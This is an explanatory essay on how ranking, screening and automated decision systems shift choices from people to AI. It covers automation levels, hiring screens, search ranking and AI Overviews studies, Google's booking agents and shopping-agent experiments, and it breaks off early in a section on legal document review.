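# How search ranking, document screening and automated decisions shift control from people to AI systems

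## What is delegated when a system ranks, screens or decides?

People and institutions delegate to an AI system when they let it carry out part of a decision that people used to make. Search engines determine which web pages a reader sees first. Software sorts job applications and legal documents, hospital systems mark suspicious areas on scans, and public offices run automated checks that grant or stop payments. In many of these cases a person still appears to make the final choice, but how much that person decides depends on what the system did beforehand.

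A recruiter has one post to fill and 1,000 applications. Software screens them all and passes 20 to her. She reviews those 20 carefully, interviews a few people and hires one. The hiring decision is formally hers, but the software makes 980 of the 999 rejections before she sees any applications.

### From a score to a selection

This kind of software first gives every application a score. In the simplest version, a programmer writes a rule that adds up points for things like years of experience and certificates. Another method uses past applications and their outcomes to learn the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. A language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read, judge and write text) needs no fixed list of features. The employer gives it the job description and the application and asks for a grade. Whatever the method, the score estimates something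 specific, such as similarity to people the firm hired before, which may not be what the employer cares about.

Ranking puts the applications in order of score. Screening adds a threshold score, and only applications above it go forward. An employer can set that score directly, at 70 for example, or decide how many applications go forward, such as the best 20. In the second case, the threshold is the twentieth-best score, which depends on who else applies, so the same application could go forward in a week with few applicants but not in a week with many.

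Two ratios describe how well a screen works. Precision is the share of the selected items that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the system finds. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well, and that the employer tries three thresholds (the figures are invented):

| Applications passed on | Suited people among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
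| 20 | 16 | 80% | 32% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| 400 | 49 | 12% | 98% |

At the strictest threshold, the recruiter gets a good shortlist, but the screen rejects 34 suitable people. She can judge precision from the 20 applications in front of her, but to judge recall she would have to read some of the other 980. A screen can therefore look excellent to its user while missing two thirds of the people she wanted.

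Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use signal detection theory, a standard account of how to tell real signals from lookalikes. The scores of the two groups overlap, so every useful threshold lets some lookalikes through and excludes some real signals. The best threshold depends on how common real signals are and how much harm each kind of error does. An employer worried about bad hires sets it high, while a hospital short of nurses sets it low. Douer and Meyer point out that a system's designers may weigh these errors differently from its operators. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement for everyone who later uses the system or is screened by it, perhaps without noticing.

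### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before hiring software existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. No robot could yet be built to do such work alone, so they described ten levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic control. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

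Level 3 is the most useful level of the scale for comparing ranking and screening, because later versions define it differently. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a condensed table in which the computer at level 3 narrows the options down to a few. In a version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the computer puts the options in order of priority. The two can have the same effect. If a recruiter receives all 1,000 applications in ranked order and stops reading after the twentieth, the ranking has worked as a screen. But she could have kept reading, which a shortlist of 20 would not have allowed.

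Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later separated the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. Hiring software may collect and analyse applications without human help, make part of the choice, and send rejection emails automatically, but leave the job offer to a person. Assigning a single level of automation to the whole system would hide these differences. Parasuraman et al. also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A recruiter who used to search through 1,000 files now compares 20, which calls for a different kind of attention.

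The scale has many critics. Sheridan and Verplank's title for their table confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied it to whole activities and teams. They also doubt that the levels can be ranked. If whoever fetches the options can filter them, and the person choosing has no other way to learn what they were, they argue, it is unclear which of the two holds the power. The recruiter is in the position of the person choosing. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with another critic of these models, agree that the models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. Others have objected that the levels give designers no guidance, though according to Sheridan's book the 1978 report was never meant to provide it. Despite these criticisms, a scale of this kind can record where the machine's part in a single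 decision ends, but it predicts little about how people will behave around the machine.

### Five steps of delegation

The five steps below simplify that work so that fields as different as web search and benefit payments can be compared. No standard defines these steps, and they match the older levels only approximately.

| Step: the system … | Example | What remains for a person | Nearest older levels |
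|---|---|---|---|
| 1. orders items | A search engine lists web pages | Reading any item, in any order | 2–3 |
| 2. removes items | Hiring software forwards 20 applications | Choosing among what is left | 3 |
| 3. recommends an outcome | Software proposes a finding on a scan for a doctor to confirm | Accepting or refusing | 4–5 |
| 4. decides unless a person objects | Benefits software stops a payment on Friday unless a caseworker steps in | A veto, in time | 6 |
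| 5. decides and acts, with people checking samples or nothing | A bank's system declines a card at the till | Checking afterwards, if at all | 7–10 |

A higher step does not mean higher stakes. A mail program that deletes junk mail without asking is at step 5, while a system that ranks transplant patients may be at step 1.

Human review means that a person checks a system's output and has the power to change it. When the system recommends, this check comes before any action, and when the system decides unless a person objects, the check has a deadline. The two arrangements differ only in what happens if the person does nothing. Douer and Meyer call the first "in the loop", where the operator must authorise an action, and the second "on the loop", where the action goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Their model gives the same result for both because it assumes a rational operator who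 weighs every case. An operator who is tired or has 300 cases waiting will often not respond, in which case no action is taken under the first arrangement and the system's decision takes effect under the second.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, booking or buying, towards a goal that a person has set. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can now easily get agents that operate a browser or a whole computer, often with broad access to email and private files. An agent can carry out several of the five steps in a single task. If a user asks it to book a hotel, it may gather the offers, discard most of them, pick one and pay without the user making any decision after the initial request.

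### How much of the choice is left

The software made 980 of the 999 rejections, or 98%. That figure is probably the one that matters to a rejected applicant. It is a weaker measure of control over who got the job, because choosing one person from the last 20 is still a substantial decision.

A second measure counts how many times the field is halved. Halving a field of 1,000 applicants about ten times leaves one person (log₂(1,000) = 9.97). If software cuts the 1,000 applications to 20, it shrinks the field by a factor of 50, which takes log₂(50) = 5.64 halvings. The software has therefore done 5.64 / 9.97, or 57%, of the narrowing, and the recruiter who picks one person from the 20 does the remaining 43%. For a field of N and a shortlist of k, the system's share is log₂(N/k) / log₂(N).

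| Shortlist | Halvings by the system | System's share of the narrowing | System's share of the rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 33% | 90% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 57% | 98% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 77% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |

By the time the system has cut the shortlist to 20 names, it has made almost all of the rejections. Its share of the narrowing keeps rising as the list gets shorter, and if it returns a single name instead of 20, the recruiter has no narrowing left to do.

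The calculation is a special case of the ratio that Douer and Meyer propose. They take the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after one knows everything the automated part did, and divide it by the total uncertainty at the start. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. When all N outcomes are equally likely, H is log₂ N, so the person's share in the recruiter's case is log₂(20) / log₂(1,000), the same 43%.

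This estimate of the system's share depends heavily on the assumptions that there is one final choice and that nobody knows anything about the candidates beforehand. If 600 of the 1,000 lack a licence that the law requires, any reader would have turned them down, so the real field is 400. The system's cut from 400 to 20 is then exactly half of the narrowing to one, and prior knowledge has lowered its share in this case.

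A second correction raises the system's share again. The recruiter's 43% counts her choice among the 20 as wholly her own, but the 20 usually arrive in order of score. If she takes the top name half of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other 19, the uncertainty left to her falls from 4.3 halvings to 3.1, and the system's share rises from 57% to 69%. Douer and Meyer found the same pattern in their main example, a weapon system that classifies targets while an operator makes the final decision on every engagement. A sensible operator defers to a reliable classifier, and the more she defers, the less her own judgement affects what happens. They conclude that the human share is often low even where people hold major functions, and that a policy of keeping "humans in the loop" can be misleading. Their model assumes stable conditions and an operator who knows how good the machine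 is, so its percentages are better for comparing designs than for judging any one of them.

The measure also does not account for who set the criteria. If the recruiter wrote "must hold a nursing licence" herself and the software only applied it, much of the software's 57% carries out her decision. But if a supplier set the criteria and will not disclose them, that 57% carries out the decisions of people she has never met. The measure also does not show whether the choice was good or whether anyone could undo it.

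### Delegation and control

Control here means people's practical ability to set what a system aims at, change its decisions and reverse them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models similarly describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security-policy centre in Beijing, adds that control requires a clear and accurate assessment of the thing being controlled as well as the means to correct its course. A recruiter who can overrule screening software but doesn't know which applicants it rejected has the means to correct it but lacks that assessment.

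Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior in their model can always overrule a subordinate, but when she knows little about the case, she does best to approve his proposal because she might otherwise pick something worse. This happens more often when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. The subordinates in the model have interests of their own, which software need not have, but the argument about information also applies to software.

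The same model explains why handing over a task need not reduce control. Suppose the superior has time to inform herself in 20% of cases, the subordinate is informed in 90%, and his favourite option is worth on average 90% as much to her as her own best one. Working alone, she gets 0.2 of the best possible result, because she does nothing when she lacks information. With him, she gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85, without counting anyone's effort. He effectively chooses in 72% of cases, yet she gets far closer to what she wanted than she would alone. If his options were worth only 10% as much to her, the total would be 0.27, and the arrangement would hardly be worth the effort. Her control therefore depends largely on whether she can find out how well his choices serve her, and end the arrangement if they serve her badly.

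The recruiter can do something similar by reading 200 of the 980 rejected applications, drawn at random. On the invented figures above, she should find about seven suited people, and can then estimate that the software missed about 34 in total. She can respond by lowering the threshold, rewriting the criteria or retrieving rejected applications. She may well have more control over hiring than a colleague who skims 1,000 applications unaided.

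Loss of control is different from delegation, and experts disagree on whether it has to be irreversible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme of responses on the difference between those two conditions, since control can still be regained in the first. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, point out that the European code does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, and they propose three degrees based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. The mildest covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, the middle one covers great damage that they can contain with difficulty, and the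 worst covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction.

A firm that uses software to screen job applications has not lost control if it can stop, but stopping takes staff, records and time as well as permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, among the ways control might be lost. On a small scale, a hiring department might lay off the people who read applications, delete rejected files after a month, and three years later receive 10,000 applications for each job. It would still have the right to switch the software off, but it would have no staff to read the applications.

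## How did search engines move from ranking pages to answering and buying?

Web search began as ranking, the first of the five steps. The engine put pages in order and the user chose which to read. Nearly thirty years later, Google writes its own answer above the links for many queries, and in the United States the conversational version of its search can handle a hotel booking as far as payment. Clicks are easy to record, so researchers have measured how these changes affect people's choices.

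### Links as votes

Early search engines relied heavily on matching words, which told them little about whether a page was any good. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, proposed a remedy in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Their method, PageRank, treats a link from one page to another as a vote. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page with several links splits its vote equally among them. For a page p:

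PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The constant d is usually 0.85. One can picture a bored surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. The PageRank of a page is the share of her time that she spends there. (Brin and Page's own version leaves out the division by N, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.)

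Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. The formula gives three equations:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

If every page starts at 0.333, the first round gives A 0.333, B 0.192 and C 0.475. Repeating the calculation with each round's new scores until they settle gives A 0.388, B 0.215 and C 0.397. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as much because it receives the whole vote of C, the highest-scoring page, while B receives only half of A's vote.

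Engineers chose the ranking rule, but the links it counted as votes came from people building websites, most of whom weren't thinking about search engines. Once a high rank was worth money, people began to trade links to improve their ranking.

### Learning from clicks

Users also supply judgements by clicking. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University reasoned that someone who passes over the first two results and clicks the third probably prefers the third to both. Software can collect many such preferences and learn ranking weights that reproduce as many of them as possible. Search companies record enormous numbers of clicks. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally monopolised search, US federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google gathers as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years.

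The trouble is that people click what they see, and they see what the engine put at the top. The standard position model separates the two influences:

P(click) = P(user looks at the rank) × P(user judges the item relevant)

Suppose that 80% of users look at rank 1 and 20% look at rank 5 (invented figures). A page at rank 1 that 30% of users would find relevant gets clicks from 24% of users, while a page at rank 5 that 60% would find relevant gets clicks from only 12%. Software that learned from raw clicks would score the worse page twice as high as the better one. Dividing each click rate by the chance that a user looks at that rank recovers the true 30% and 60%. The cleanest way to measure that chance is to move the same page to a different rank.

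Joachims and colleagues did this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). A few dozen Cornell students answered set questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. For some of them, a program between Google and the screen secretly swapped the top two results. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen quoted the resulting click rates, which are easiest to read when arranged by result:

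| | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| The result Google had ranked first | 42% | 12% |
| The result Google had ranked second | 34% | 8% |

Across each row, the top place drew about four times as many clicks as the second. Down each column, the result that Google rated higher drew only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many clicks as the other one in the same place. The sample was small and every participant was a student, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. Eye-tracking showed that students looked at the first two results about equally often, so the fourfold difference did not come from failing to see the second, and the position model cannot explain it. Students seem to have judged a result more relevant because it came first.

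In a related experiment, reported in *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke, Joachims and colleagues also reversed entire result lists. The students looked at more results before choosing, which suggests they noticed a problem, but they still found the right answer less often.

Pages ranked higher get more clicks, and those clicks help them keep their position unless engineers correct for the effect of ranking. The other pages are still on the list, and a user who distrusts the order can scroll down to them, but few do.

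### Search results and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change votes as well as clicks. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would choose. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and chose again. In the American experiments, all participants could reach the same 30 pages about Australia's 2010 election, but the order varied. One group saw the pages favouring one candidate first, a second group saw those favouring his rival first, and a third group saw a mixture.

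In the large US online experiment, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%. This is a percentage of the people who supported him beforehand, not of all participants. If 100 of 200 undecided voters support him at the start, 137 do at the end, a shift of 18.5 percentage points. If undecided voters make up a tenth of the electorate, that is under two points of the whole vote, which would still decide a close election.

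The design also made persuasion easy, because the Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, had no other source to consult, and chose again within minutes. The effect was smaller among Indian voters, who were in the middle of a real campaign in 2014. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they provide no evidence that any search engine has ranked candidates this way.

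Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017) and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated it. People who knew about the bias still followed it to a degree, which suggests that labels alone won't solve the problem. Epstein and Li (2024) found shifts of about 18% to 31% on questions such as whether artificial intelligence is dangerous.

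Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), a team that did not include Epstein, reached a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, a preregistered study of five debated topics among people with mild opinions. The lists were balanced overall, and changing their order made no difference to how far attitudes moved. Attitude change seemed to depend on which side made up the majority of the results a person opened. The two sets of findings may be compatible if order has its effect by determining what people read. In that case, someone who reads evenly down a balanced list is fairly safe from the effect, but a reader who sees a single answer can't do that.

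### Answers above the links

Google has put short extracts from web pages above its results for over a decade. In 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, in which a version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes a new text from pages that the search system retrieves and links to its sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users and points out that, unlike a chatbot, the feature reaches people who never asked for it.

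Before 2026, most estimates of how AI Overviews affected clicks compared different periods, or compared queries that produced an overview with queries that did not. Those comparisons are unreliable because the queries that trigger an overview are often ones that a short text can answer anyway. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and accepted only those who used Google as their main search engine and desktop Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part. Each installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374,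 the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up so that no gap would reveal the change. For the remaining 295, it sent every query to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

Overviews came up in about 41% of the searches. The latest version of Agarwal's *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026) reports that an overview reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and increased searches without such a click by 34.5%. The first draft gave 38% and 33%, which other papers still quote. According to the trade site PPC Land, people made 0.37 clicks per search with an overview and 0.62 without one, and the share of searches with no click was 73% with an overview and 54% without. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches people made did not change. On queries that produced no overview, the groups behaved alike, as expected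 if the extension changed nothing else.

Almost all of the effect came from overviews in the top position, where more than 87% of them appeared. Removing a top overview raised clicks by 88%, while removing a lower one had no measurable effect. Google decides which queries get a top overview, so the comparison between positions is not randomized, but it fits older findings about position. The first ordinary result gained the most when the overview was removed.

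The 39.8% figure applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, the control group made about 0.53 outside clicks per search. Overviews reduced clicks by roughly 0.41 × 0.25 = 0.10 per search, so total clicks were about 16% lower than they would otherwise have been. That is a large loss for a website that depends on search traffic, and it will grow if Google shows overviews on more queries.

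At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it on five-point scales. The groups did not differ on any of the three. Over 95% of participants had not noticed a change or were unsure whether there had been one, so it is unlikely that they were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the ratings could miss a small benefit, since someone who saves ten seconds on every third search may not report greater satisfaction with Google two weeks later. The survey also could not establish whether people ended up with correct answers. The sample included only American desktop users who do paid studies, and it fell short of the 1,500 people Agarwal and Sen had planned for when they preregistered the study. Even so, if overviews were as large an improvement as their place on the page suggests, these ratings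 should probably show some sign of it.

Participants who stayed in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, against 0.53 in the control group, and rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale. Agarwal and Sen treat these figures as exploratory because many others left or found ways around the extension. Those who left were probably the people who disliked AI Mode most. On the other hand, Agarwal and Sen had forced AI Mode on the group for every query, including those where a user only wants to reach her bank's home page.

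Observational data point in the same direction. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, recruited by the Pew Research Center to be as representative as possible. Users clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query and each person's habits, but Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. They also retrieved the result pages in April, weeks after some of the searches, so a few may have differed from what users saw. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website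 Traffic* (2026), by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, which overviews presumably did not affect at first. Xu and colleagues cite it as finding that traffic fell by about 15%.

If 99 in 100 readers do not open the cited sources, the accuracy of the summary matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026 and collected the overviews, the cited pages and the ordinary results. The cited websites had a higher average credibility score than those on the first page of results, contrary to an earlier audit that used cruder categories. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that first page. The overviews therefore do more than condense the results below them, and a user cannot tell from those results which sources the system considered.

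The researchers then split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with its cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of all claims, and for 7.0% the text that the researchers could retrieve did not mention the claim. An unsupported claim can still be true, so 11% is not an error rate. Claims that cited good sources were hardly more likely to be supported than the rest, so better sources alone would not fix the problem.

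Google also decides when to give an answer. In the audit, overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. They appeared much less often on politically sensitive topics. Google says it holds them back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects, but it does not publish the criteria. Caution about politics seems reasonable given the voter experiments, but Google decides where to apply it, and outsiders can only find the limits by running thousands of queries.

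### How many searches end without a click?

Estimates of how many searches end without a click differ by a factor of more than two. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate from SparkToro, an audience-research firm, that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to a public website. SparkToro's figure for 2024 was 58.5%. Datos, a company that sells browsing data, gives much lower figures in its quarterly reports. In March 2025, 27.2% of searches ended without a click, up from 24.4% a year earlier, while 40.3% led to an ordinary result.

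Much of the gap seems to come from definitions. SparkToro's 58.5% included 21.4% in which the user typed another query, while Datos separates follow-up searches from those where the user does nothing more. Clicks to Google's own services, such as YouTube and Maps, also cause confusion because they count as clicks but not as visits to the rest of the web. Some of the apparent ten-point rise in SparkToro's figures may reflect a change of supplier, since the 2024 figure used browsing data from Datos and the 2026 figure used data from its competitor Similarweb.

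Agarwal and Sen count a search as clickless if the user opened no unpaid outside result, even if she clicked an advertisement. By that definition, about 60% of all searches in their control group were clickless. Their experiment suggests that the overviews caused about 8 of every 100 searches to end this way (0.41 × 0.19). The other 52 would have ended without a click anyway. People used Google to check the weather and their spelling long before it had a language model, but headline writers who announce the end of the click tend to attribute those searches to AI too.

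### Google's case, and the publishers' problem

Google disputes much of this evidence. It said that Pew's work used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", and Liz Reid, who runs its search products, has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who had seen overviews and people who had not on three measures of click quality: how long they stayed on the sites they clicked through to, how often they went straight back, and how many left within ten seconds without doing anything.

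At the start of December 2026, Google began showing website owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said half of the sites that appear daily in these features get a higher click-through rate from them than from search overall, according to Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*. But in an early check of ten sites, search consultant Nati Elimelech found a click-through rate of 2.7% from the AI features, compared with 7.1% from web search, as Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* reports. Both findings can be true, because Google counts each site once, while Elimelech's average gives more weight to sites that appear more often.

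Publishers want to know how many clicks they would have had without the overview, which neither figure measures. One site tried to find out by opting out of the AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that estimate and a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings. So the features sent the site traffic, but some of those visitors might have come through its regular listings anyway.

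An opt-out gives publishers some control, and courts and regulators have been debating whether to require one. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, notes that Judge Mehta refused to order one in September 2025 because no publisher had testified, and she argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now supplies the missing evidence. Agarwal and Sen are more cautious. They say their study does not establish a breach of competition law, and they doubt that opting out would bring visitors back. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks in their data, and a publisher that opts out still has to compete with an answer written from other sites' pages.

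Google could remove AI Overviews tomorrow, as a browser extension did for 374 people, but that wouldn't restore websites that had closed in the meantime. The ranked list is a useful fallback only as long as there are good pages to rank. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that shut down after losing 90% of its traffic once AI Overviews arrived, though one blog is weak evidence and other causes may have contributed.

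### From answering to booking

When a search engine gives an answer, the user still has to act on it. In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that search would take over some of that work too. Information agents watch the web in the background for what the user has described. In Google's example, someone looking for a flat lists her requirements once, and the agent tells her when a suitable listing appears. The agents reached subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in June, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026). Although the user gives up very little by having an agent, since she can still search for herself, it shows her only the listings it selects as matches. If it misinterprets "quiet street", she may never learn about the flat she would have taken.

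Google can also phone businesses for users. In late 2025 it offered to call nearby shops for American shoppers to ask about stock and prices, and the May announcement extended calling to home repair, beauty and pet care, for release in the United States over the summer. The system reports back, and the user decides what to do with the information. For plumbers, cleaners and similar trades, AI Mode added direct booking and quote links in November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Adds Booking & Quote Links For Home Services*. In these bookings, the business may be the one delegating a decision to software. Jobber, one of the software firms involved, confirms assessment visits automatically unless the tradesperson has switched on an approval setting.

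The move from ranking pages to buying goes furthest in hotel booking. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026), Google's own description, explains the process. The user describes her trip and preferences, and AI Mode returns a list of hotels with reviews and "key factors to compare". She picks one and asks AI Mode to complete the booking. She then sees a list of sellers, some with a button marked "Continue on Google". If she presses it, she chooses a room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy, and pays through Google Pay. The hotel or travel site remains the legal seller and handles complaints. The service started on 27 August 2026, in English and only in the United States, with ten partners including Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott.

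The user still chooses the hotel, seller and room, and authorises the payment. The system chooses which hotels she sees and which of their features to compare. AI Mode does less for flights. It can search fares and send price alerts, but the user buys the ticket on the airline's website or another booking site. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, attributes this more to how airlines sell tickets, fraud controls and complicated fares than to any weakness in the models.

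Small layout decisions can further narrow users' choices. Byers told the travel news site PhocusWire that the aim is to show comprehensive results, including sellers that do not take part in direct booking. In November a user posted screenshots in which a pop-up for Expedia's "Continue on Google" offer at $170 covered the hotel's own price of $158. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google* reported the screenshots, though its author had not seen the design himself. They may show only a short-lived test. But because the top position alone has a strong effect on clicks, a box that covers the cheaper offer could matter more than anything in the underlying model.

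In Brazil, a user can similarly ask AI Mode for a Christmas dinner for eight and have it add the ingredients to a basket at the supermarket chain Carrefour, as Exame's *Google agora monta carrinho de compras no Carrefour com IA* (2026) describes. The user then reviews the basket and pays on Carrefour's website. How much she decides at that stage depends on whether she checks each item or only glances at the total.

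### What shopping agents choose

If the user skips that last review, the agent's own preferences determine the purchase. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a test environment for measuring those preferences. ACES gives an agent a shopping request and a mock online shop. The researchers can randomly change the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels, so any change in what the agent buys must come from what they altered.

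The agents all favoured the top row of the page, but their preferred columns differed by model. A seller therefore cannot count on one best position, as it could when people read a results page from the top. The agents also avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those the platform endorsed. Like people, they preferred lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied sharply between models.

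In some product categories, the agents' purchases were concentrated on a few items. Human shoppers have different habits and notice different things, so their purchases are more spread out. If a million customers use the same model, its quirks affect all their purchases, and an update could shift a large share of a market's sales overnight even if no customer's preferences had changed.

The researchers also gave a seller its own agent, which adjusted the product's description to appeal to the buying agents. Successful rewrites raised the product's market share by between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, with no change to the product or its price. Some of this gain could come from models' tendency to favor machine-written text. Whatever the cause, the practice resembles the earlier trade in links, except that a customer who never opens the page cannot notice the sales talk.

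ACES is a simulation that used models from 2025, and newer models may have weaker or different position effects. The sellers' gains are also based on the assumption that agents do most of the buying, which is far from true today. Still, the experiment is quite direct evidence of what people hand over to agents. Two customers who type the same request into different agents may receive different products for reasons neither could identify.

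### Where each stage falls on the five steps

| Stage | Step | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked links | 1, often close to 2 in practice | Can open any result, and mostly opens one near the top |
| AI Overview | 3 | Accepts the answer or reads the pages below it |
| Information agent | 2 | Writes the request and sees only the matches |
| Call to a business | 5 for the call itself | Decides what to do with the reply |
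| Hotel list in AI Mode | 2 | Picks from the hotels on the list |
| Hotel checkout in AI Mode | 3 | Chooses seller and room, then pays |
| Shopping agent in ACES | 5 | Writes the request |

The AI Overview is the hardest to place, but step 3 is the better fit because the overview contains one proposed answer, and a user who reads it and leaves has accepted that answer. It could also be called step 1 with a summary added, since every link is still on the page.

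Little more than a confirmation tap separates the hotel checkout from the shopping agent in ACES, and Google is already building a way to do without that tap. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026) describes a payments protocol in which the user sets limits in advance and the agent carries a tamper-proof mandate to pay within them. Google planned to introduce it first in Gemini Spark, a separate product from Search. With such a mandate, the user's last decision could be to set a spending limit, days before the purchase, for products she has not yet seen.

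## How did document screening move from sorting files to ruling on them?

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, during a stage called discovery. The side that holds the documents searches its own files and hands over those that match the request, which lawyers call responsive. The side that asked sees only what its opponent hands over. If the two sides disagree about the search method, a judge decides. Those rulings show when lawyers gave more of the reading to software, from keyword searches in the 1980s to a language model that decided which documents were relevant in 2026.

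### What keyword search missed

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested a keyword system that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The system held just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages). The two lead defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and work on each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

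To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the database where they expected to find other relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests they measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The 20% is an upper limit, because Blair and Maron could not count relevant documents in the parts they had not sampled.

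The lawyers were astonished, because about four out of five documents that reached them had been useful.

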